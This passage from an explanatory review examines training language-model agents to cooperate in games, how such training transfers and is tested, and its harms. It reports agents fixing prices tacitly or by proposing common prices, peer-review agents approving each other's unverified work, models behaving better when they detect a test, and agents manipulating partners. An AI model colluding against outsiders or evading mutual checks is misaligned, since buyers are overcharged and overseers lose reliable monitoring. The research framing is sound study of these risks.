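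Hsing and colleagues chose their examples in a way that makes this kind of exploitation more likely. They kept examples containing arguments for cooperating whatever the opponent did and removed those containing reasoning about retaliation. A seed may therefore lead its team to keep cooperating with opponents that keep defecting. The study's main measures, cooperation and the teams' total payoff, don't show how much a hostile team could win.

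Some cooperation persisted after the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary agents, though it fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent. The remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, so they may have continued a pattern that was working without adopting the seeds' reasons for cooperating.

An agent that strangers can easily persuade to cooperate may be just as easy to persuade to defect. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

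### Training with varied partners

Weis and colleagues trained small models partly against randomly drawn programs, and the models learned to adapt to their partners. To measure this skill, the researchers also tested agents trained only against such programs. When these agents played against several fixed strategies, they identified each one within a single game and moved towards the best response to it. Their weights stayed fixed during the test, so the adaptation came from what they had seen in that game.

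An agent can adapt well to a partner without cooperating with it. For example, the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect every time. The learners cooperated with each other only because each could put pressure on the other. The test partners also came from the same family of strategies as the training partners, and the game had two moves. A partner that negotiates in words, or waits 50 rounds before betraying the agent, would be a harder test.

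### Moral training in other games

Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, then tested it in other games. *MoralReason* (2025) describes the result as a successful transfer to similar games, but argues that this similarity and the long training make it hard to prove that the model learned anything general.

That criticism is fair for games with two labelled moves. A model could learn to choose the cooperative-looking move unless its partner had just defected, then do the same in any game with similar-looking payoffs. Trust-and-Split, where no move is labelled as defection, would be a harder test because the agent has to understand how its claim affects its partner.

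Hsing and colleagues tested a larger change of game by moving their seed, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive. Agents trade in pairs and can break their promises. The researchers told every agent to exploit others. Even so, 91.5 per cent of encounters ended in a completed trade when all the agents were fine-tuned, compared with 21.6 per cent when none were. Survival was 85 per cent with fine-tuning and 13 per cent without it.

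This is good evidence that the cooperative habit carried over to a new game and persisted despite a contrary instruction. But all 100 agents had the same fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test whether they would cooperate with different kinds of partners.

In mixed populations, the seeds had little effect on how ordinary agents treated each other. Ordinary agents completed 34.8 per cent of their trades with one another when the population had no seeds, 30.2 per cent when it was 40 per cent seeds, and 38.2 per cent when it was half seeds. In Sugarscape, a seed can talk to only one agent at a time, whereas in the Red-Black Game it addresses its whole team.

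The seeds did somewhat better in a public-goods game, where ordinary agents contributed about a quarter more with four seeds present than with none.

### When the wrong lesson carries over

Practice in one game can also make agents do worse in another. Madmoun and Lahlou had four models play simpler games to prepare for a ten-round public-goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, and the researchers added it to the models' later prompts. The models' weights did not change, so "training" here means reading advice based on earlier games.

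| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A short public-goods game | 199.0 |
| Three simpler games in random order | 182.0 |
| Three simpler games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| The planned order with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The planned course cut payoffs by 27.4 per cent. It began with two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that lasted only three rounds, where defection makes sense for players who care only about points. The lessons from these games were that cooperation would fail, and the agents applied them to a longer game where it might have worked. One agent decided to defect in the first round because, after the earlier games, it expected mutual defection.

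Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from the planned course. When they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the figure fell below 5 per cent and payoffs rose above those of agents with no preparation, so the games themselves did not appear to do harm. The higher payoffs may not reflect more cooperation, because the paper reports a cooperation rate of zero with both the original lessons and the neutral advice.

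Reward training could produce a similar pessimism if most of the training games favour defection, but this experiment did not test that. A designer can reduce the risk by including long games from the start, so that an agent learns to check whether cooperation can increase its reward before it gives up.

Communication also helped in some games more than others. In the stag hunt, letting each agent send one word raised cooperation among four different models from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In that game, an agent that says it will cooperate has no reason to do otherwise if it expects the others to cooperate too.

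In the public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. Agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100 per cent and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. But there were four players, so an agent got back every token it contributed and only had to coordinate with the others. The experiments therefore show that brief messages help agents coordinate, but not that they protect an agent whose partners gain by lying.

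### Reciprocity without labelled moves

Tit-for-tat is hard to carry from game to game because it needs to know which move counts as cooperation. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, define a reciprocating agent by what it values instead. Agent *i* chooses the action with the highest value of

*U*<sub>i</sub> = *R*<sub>i</sub> + Σ *B*<sub>ij</sub>*R*<sub>j</sub>

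*R*<sub>i</sub> is its own payoff, *R*<sub>j</sub> is the payoff of another player *j*, and *B*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability it assigns to *j* being the same kind of reciprocator. The sum covers all the other players.

Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. Helping is worth −1 + 3*B*, so the agent helps if *B* is above 1/3. *B* starts at 1/2, so the agent helps a stranger. If the stranger then refuses to help for no apparent reason, the agent concludes that the stranger is probably selfish, *B* falls close to zero and the agent stops helping. *B* falls much less if the stranger had reason to think the agent was selfish, because the refusal could then be justified.

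Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the rule on an unlimited set of games with unlabelled options and randomly drawn costs, benefits and numbers of options. They simulated the evolution of hand-written strategies and did not train a network. When each pair met at least three times, reciprocators became the most common type, ahead of selfish and unconditionally generous players. The same rule worked unchanged when pairs met only once, if enough other players could watch.

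The reciprocators coped well with accidental moves but badly with mistaken observations. In the version where pairs met once, selfish players took over when observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of actions. Each reciprocator acts as if everyone saw what it saw, so one that misreads an action will also misjudge what others should do next.

The rule carries over because it depends on payoffs, not on what the moves are called. But the simulation gave every agent the exact payoffs and a short list of the types of agent it might meet. A language model in a real negotiation would have to estimate what its partner wants and would meet many more types. An agent following the rule also gives no weight to the welfare of players it believes are not reciprocators, so the rule is a poor guide to treating outsiders.

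### From games to real work

Softmax, the start-up behind the button essay, makes the boldest claim about transfer. It says on its website that the skills an agent learns in its games, including cooperation and negotiation, "carry into the real world".

Its earlier project, described in Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, placed agents in randomly chosen teams and looked for those whose teams did better than others, which is a sensible measure of how good a teammate an agent is. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents gathered resources and defended their colony for a collective score. No agent could gain by letting the team down, so the game tested agents' ability to cooperate much more than their willingness.

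The software for that project, CoGames, no longer works. Coworld has replaced it, according to the package's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software (*cogames*, 2026). Softmax's documentation describes a Coworld as a packaged game with its own rules and protocol. Developers upload a program that plays one seat, request matches against opponents they choose, and can then enter the program in a league. They can improve the program by training a model's weights or just by changing its prompt, memory or code, so a rise in the league is not necessarily evidence of training in the sense used here.

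In August 2026, Softmax listed 44 Coworlds, some of them versions of the same game. Many reward winning, including adaptations of StarCraft, Catan and Magic: The Gathering. A few involve negotiation. In Cogherence, three to six agents make non-binding promises and bid for one heart each turn, and the agent with the most hearts at the end wins. As in standard Diplomacy, allies are still rivals for first place. Paintbot is a better test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, because in one of its formats each team combines agents from two developers.

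Softmax cites no experiment on its website to support its claim about the real world, and none of the studies discussed here tested Coworld agents on real work. A developer could run such a test by assigning the same job to an agent from before league play and a version from after it, each working alongside other companies' agents. The comparison should cover each version's own output, how much useful work its whole group completed, and how often it broke agreements.

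### What can spoil a test

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may cooperate by repeating a familiar answer. Removing the game's name is not enough to prevent this, since Gemini recognised the dilemma behind *CoopEval*'s neutral labels. A model could also recognise the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying each by 8 and adding 7 gives the less familiar payoffs 47, 31, 15 and 7 without changing the incentives.

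A model may still recognise the structure, so the test should include some games that resemble a famous dilemma but have a different best answer. In one, everyone might do better by choosing the move that usually means defection. Such games should distinguish agents that have learned to consider consequences from those that repeat a stock answer.

The wording of a game can change how much models cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. When Hsing and colleagues tested different team sizes, adding one seed to a team of five raised cooperation from 32 to 36 per cent in the trade war, but from 38 to 80 per cent in the dispute over chips. Each figure comes from only five runs, so some of the difference may be chance. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* cites work by Lorè and Heydari, who also found that the story around a game can influence models' decisions. A test with one story may therefore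 measure a model's response to that story more than its willingness to cooperate.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which it can recognize from round numbers, point totals or a neat list of moves. Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model could notice without writing it down. A stronger check is to present the same choice during ordinary work. For example, an agent might need to decide whether to free a shared server that another agent is waiting for. If it cooperates in the game but doesn't free the server, its game score is a poor predictor of how it behaves in ordinary work.

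### A sounder test

A developer could start by testing an agent in four combinations: familiar partners in a familiar game, new partners in that game, familiar partners in a new game, and new partners in a new game. Suppose the agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time in the first case, 76 per cent when only the partners are new, 45 per cent when only the game is new, and 42 per cent when both are new. The agent's main difficulty is then the new game, which the developer could not have learned by testing only the last combination.

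The new partners should include people as well as agents from several model families, with both reciprocators and stubborn bargainers among them. The developer should not use these partners in training or in choosing which version of the agent to release. Otherwise the developer may choose a version that happens to suit the test partners, much as the Concordia teams seem to have fitted their agents to the public scenarios.

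Some partners should be greedy intruders, because fixed defectors are too easy for an agent to spot within a few rounds. The developer should also freeze the agent and train a new partner to take as much from it as possible. The developer should first check that this attacker can exploit an agent known to be vulnerable, since a failed attack is only reassuring if the attacker is competent. In several Melting Pot scenarios, the exploiters did no better than random players.

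The Trust-and-Split results from Piche and colleagues show why the developer should report welfare and exploitability separately. In the table, the loss to a greedy partner is 27.5 minus the agent's score, where 27.5 is the number of points each agent earns when both are greedy.

| Training | Points with its own kind | Loss to a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 0 |
| Summed points | 49.9 | 10.0 |
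| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 1.3 |

Averaging the two results can hide the weakness. If one partner in ten is greedy and the rest are the agent's own kind, the agent trained on summed points averages 46.7 points and the one trained with Advantage Alignment averages 40.1. The summed-points agent keeps its lead until almost half of its partners are greedy. But a greedy partner earns 50.6 points from it, slightly more than the 49.9 it would earn by cooperating, so a selfish developer has a reason to deploy more greedy agents. A greedy partner earns only 30 points against the agent trained with Advantage Alignment.

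Neither column shows how the background players fare. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring those players' rewards and how equally they are shared. A visitor that adapts quickly may gain by taking from the background players, and it would still get a higher score on the usual Melting Pot measure.

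## When does training for cooperation do harm?

Unlike the background players in a cooperation test, customers and other people outside the game usually have no rewards that researchers can measure, so agents can cooperate at their expense and still score well. Cooperation that harms outsiders is collusion. It is usually secret and often breaks a law or rule, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). But AI systems may also collude without exchanging a message, and it can be hard to tell whether they intended to.

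### Price-fixing is a repeated dilemma

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. If they agree to make 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. A firm that breaks the agreement by making 4 earns 20 and leaves the other with 15.

| | Column makes 3 | Column makes 4 |
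|---|---|---|
| Row makes 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Row makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which making 3 units is cooperating and making 4 is defecting. If the firms meet repeatedly and punish cheating by competing for ever, the earlier formula says that the agreement holds when the chance of another round is

*δ* ≥ (20 − 18) / (20 − 16) = 1/2

The threshold was also 1/2 in the original prisoner's dilemma, but this game has buyers. Some would pay almost 12 for a unit and others much less, and each gains the difference between what the unit is worth to them and what they pay. With *Q* units sold, the buyers' total gain is *Q*<sup>2</sup>/2.

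| | Firms compete | Firms collude |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Units sold | 8 | 6 |
| Firms' joint profit | 32 | 36 |
| Buyers' gain | 32 | 18 |
| Total | 64 | 54 |

The buyers lose 14. The firms gain 4 of that. The other 10 goes to no one, because the firms never make two units that buyers would have paid about 5 each for.

An environment that scored only the players' profits would record an improvement from 32 to 36. The methods that sustain cooperation in other settings would also sustain this cartel. Agents trained on summed profits would restrict output, agents that reciprocate would punish a firm that sold more, and a contract with a fine above 2 points would make the agreement binding. Even *CoopEval* counts two sellers who both charge the top price in the traveler's dilemma as fully cooperative, because their customers aren't in the game.

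### Algorithms that keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each firm used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation. The firms also learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, and their Q-learners' profits were 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money.

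Other algorithms often compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learners in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Excluding one algorithm that often kept prices high, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million periods.

Language models can reach high prices much faster because they need no training in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave two GPT-4 agents the pricing problem that Calvano's algorithms had faced. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, kept notes, and were told to maximise long-run profit. They were not told to collude, or that their competitor was a machine. The study tested two prompts, each in 21 runs of 300 periods, and prices ended above the competitive level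 with both.

One prompt repeated the importance of profit and brought the firms close to monopoly profits. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and led to markedly lower prices. The agents could already state this when asked, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Concern about price wars also contributed to high prices. When the researchers reset a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices.

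The evidence on newer models is mixed. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu used the same protocol with GPT-5.2 and found cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Average profits were 1.14 times the competitive level, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their sessions lasted 100 periods instead of 300, and prices in two sessions were still falling at the end, so the two teams may have measured different stages of the same process.

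The way a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language models kept prices high when they set a price every period after reading the full price history. When they saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 periods, they moved towards competitive prices. The number of sellers matters too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient language-model sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Mixing in Q-learning sellers ended the collusion.

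Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms chose quantities, as in the worked example, but sold several products, and the language models divided the products between them. Where agents can talk, one may propose a cartel. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to its rivals and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked".

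Real customers have probably already paid higher prices because of this. From 2017, German petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing software that was much simpler than a language model. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

### Reciprocal partners and cartel prices

Most of these studies prompted models without training them. Tran and Yu also used GRPO to train language models in the pricing game, with profit as the reward, so their results bear directly on the design of training environments. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small.

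In self-play, the agents learned to price near the competitive level. Self-play also made agents greedy in Trust-and-Split, which hurt both players, but in a market the same greed benefits buyers. When the model was trained against a tit-for-tat seller that copied its last price, it learned to charge about the monopoly price in all three runs. Two copies of the trained agent then earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Training with partners that reciprocate, a standard way to teach cooperation, had taught the agent to overcharge. Two other small models trained the same way did not end up with high prices.

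Prices can be high even if no seller would punish a rival for cutting them. Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy, and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two versions. The agents trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid being punished for price cuts, but had not learned to punish cuts themselves. They did not respond when a rival cut its price by 10 per cent, so a seller could have profited from such a cut.

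By contrast, after training against a seller that kept undercutting, copies of the agent charged high prices when competing with each other in seven of nine runs. In four of those runs, they also made a 10 per cent price cut unprofitable by matching it. The agents had learned to match cuts to protect themselves from being undercut, and this also happened to sustain a cartel. The cartel was fragile because cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

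Buyers pay too much in both cases, but the remedies differ. One new seller willing to cut prices could break up the first arrangement but would face retaliation in the second.

High prices can also carry over to new markets. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) improved agents' instructions over several rounds to raise profits. The agents went on colluding in markets that the process had not used, which a developer who checked only whether cooperation transfers to new settings would count as a success.

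### Agents that stop checking each other

Some methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on one system finding fault with another. Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the systems learn to collude.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this with pairs of agents that reviewed each other's coding work. The rules let an agent approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were always too long to send through the message channel, so agents could obey only by rejecting everything. Approving usually earned more because the reward depended on whether the verdict was correct, and the agents began to approve each other's work without having read the complete logs.

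Cahyono then told the agents that the rewards had stopped. GPT-6-Luna pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56 per cent of episodes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in all of them. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit. A fresh agent that replaced one member of a pair refused to approve unverified work when there was no reward, but often learned to approve it when the reward continued.

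The agents could not follow the rule and still do useful work, so their collusion was less sinister than a cartel's. Once complete logs could get through, the colluding agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Improving the conditions for honest checking therefore worked immediately, while a 10-point penalty for each unverified approval had no significant effect.

Harmful cooperation has also occurred outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. There is no evidence that training for cooperation caused this.

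### Cooperative agents that others exploit

Training can also make an agent so generous that others take advantage of it. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this problem in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. Over 10,000 generations, 1,024 simulated people played a public-goods game in groups of five, and those who earned more left more descendants. AI agents replaced some of each player's neighbours.

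In a public goods game with five players, contributing pays only if the multiplier is at least 5. Making every AI agent contribute did not change this threshold or make the simulated people more willing to contribute.

In a second version, each player could decide how often the agents around it contributed. The players evolved to defect while making the agents contribute. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and all four neighbours are agents that contribute 1 point each. A player then gains 3 × 4 / 5 = 2.4 points by keeping its own point, but only 3 × 5 / 5 − 1 = 2 by contributing it.

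This result follows closely from the assumption that a player loses nothing when the agents it controls contribute. Hintze and Adami compare it to a driver who could program other people's cars to give way. If players lost the points their agents contributed, each point would return only 0.6 to the player, and they would stop the agents from contributing as well, ending both the exploitation and the public good.

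The third version worked better. Here the agents copied the player, contributing as often as it did. If a share *ρ* of a player's *k* neighbours are such agents, its contribution brings *ρk* others with it, so contributing pays when the multiplier *r* satisfies

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1)

With four neighbours, the required multiplier falls from 5 to 1.67 when half are mimics and to 1 when all are. Adami concludes that it may be better to "stand firm against a bad actor" than always to be good (quoted in *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, The Brighter Side of News).

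The simulation represented people only as probabilities of contributing, and the mimics observed them perfectly, so the numbers are weak evidence of how real people would behave. The general point is consistent with the training results, in which agents trained on summed rewards gave too much to greedy partners. But copying doesn't protect outsiders, because an agent that mirrors a price-fixer will fix prices too.

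### Can cooperative skills be kept from manipulators?

The skills behind cooperation also have harmful uses. An agent that can work out what a partner wants can also find the partner's weaknesses. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that learning to send believable messages can help an agent lie, and that an agent able to make binding promises can also make credible threats. The learner that deceived GPT-OSS-120B and the negotiators that faked concessions had learned to influence their partners without learning to treat them well.

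They hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits its participants, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that they expect to be smaller in many cases. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides improve, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up. Finally, they point to history, in which large cooperative groups such as cities and states seem to have outperformed smaller parasitic ones.

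The cartel example shows why it matters that gains are widely shared. The firms gained 4 by cooperating, but the buyers lost 14. Buyers with equally capable agents might organise and refuse to pay 6, but buyers without them could not. The chess comparison has the same limit. In Anthropic's market for used goods, people with the weaker model got worse prices and barely noticed.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One is conversation without binding commitments, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. Another is making commitments together, through contracts, instead of alone. Both ideas are useful, but GPT-OSS-120B didn't ignore the false messages even though it could have, and a cartel agreement is also a contract that all its members accept. A safer rule would give the people a contract could harm a say in it.

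Hammond and colleagues put more weight on testing models together for manipulation and collusion, and on changing training data or methods to reduce tendencies such as vengefulness. They also warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies build the agents independently. A developer could at least measure how well an agent manipulates people and other agents before and after cooperation training. If its success at manipulation rises faster than its success at reaching deals that benefit everyone, the training has mostly made it better at manipulation.

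### Scoring the people outside the game

The most direct remedy is to include effects on outsiders in the reward. Tewolde argues that evaluations should identify who benefits from cooperation and who is made worse off by it. He is also studying whether rules that support useful cooperation make collusion easier.

Simply adding the buyers' gain to each firm's reward would favor buyers too much. The total is highest when the firms make 12 units and give them away, which leaves buyers with a gain of 72 and the firms with nothing. No company would want an agent trained to do that. The designer could instead charge each firm for part of what buyers lose compared with ordinary competition. The cartel earns each firm 2 extra points and leaves buyers with 14 fewer, so charging each firm more than one seventh of the buyers' loss makes the cartel unprofitable.

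In a simulation, the designer knows what buyers would pay, so can calculate this penalty. Deciding whose losses should count is harder. A firm that breaks the cartel by making a fourth unit lowers its rival's profit from 18 to 15, but raises the buyers' gain from 18 to 24.5. A penalty for harming anyone outside one's own firm would discourage such competition. Agents might also learn to protect only the types of outsider whose losses counted in training, so the final tests should include others, such as a neighbour affected by pollution. None of the studies discussed here trained a language model with buyers' losses in its reward.

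### Games in which the agent should refuse

Some training games should offer a profitable agreement that the agent ought to turn down. For example, a rival might propose that they both charge the same price, or a colleague might ask the agent to approve unchecked work. If refusing loses the agent points, the designer has to make up the loss, or the agent will learn to stop refusing, as many of Cahyono's newcomers did.

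An agent could also report the proposal. Competition authorities often reduce penalties for the first cartel member that confesses, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how measures against human collusion could apply to AI agents. Rewarding every report would encourage false accusations. If a correct report earns 2 points and a false one loses 8, an agent raises its expected score by reporting only when it is more than 80 per cent sure the report is correct.

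The environment also needs innocent agreements that resemble cartels. Two firms may reasonably share a delivery van or adopt a common safety standard, and an agent trained only on cartels might learn to refuse any deal with a competitor.

Refusal training has a large gap because agents can collude without receiving a proposal that they could refuse. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment saw only prices. A developer can look for this kind of collusion with Tran and Yu's test, but should check the price level as well as how the agent responds to a price cut. An agent that has learned only to avoid punishment will pass a test for retaliation while still overcharging.

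### Who has to answer for the agent

Keeping an agent answerable to the person it represents prevents some of these harms. An agent that must get approval before giving away its user's money or abandoning a task is harder for others to exploit. The user should be able to see what the agent promised and received in return.

An agent's loyalty to its client does not protect the client's customers, however. An agent that fixes prices serves its firm well, and managers who receive a report of the price-fixing may not pass it on. The firm therefore has to be accountable to someone outside it. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Hammond and colleagues note that the law on responsibility for harm done by AI agents is still underdeveloped.

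*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions, after finding tacit collusion even with a seven-billion-parameter model. Certifying the model alone would miss much of the risk. Bichler and colleagues found that the information an agent received and how often it changed prices could determine whether a market was competitive. An inspector would therefore have to test the agent as the firm uses it, against the kinds of competitors it will face.
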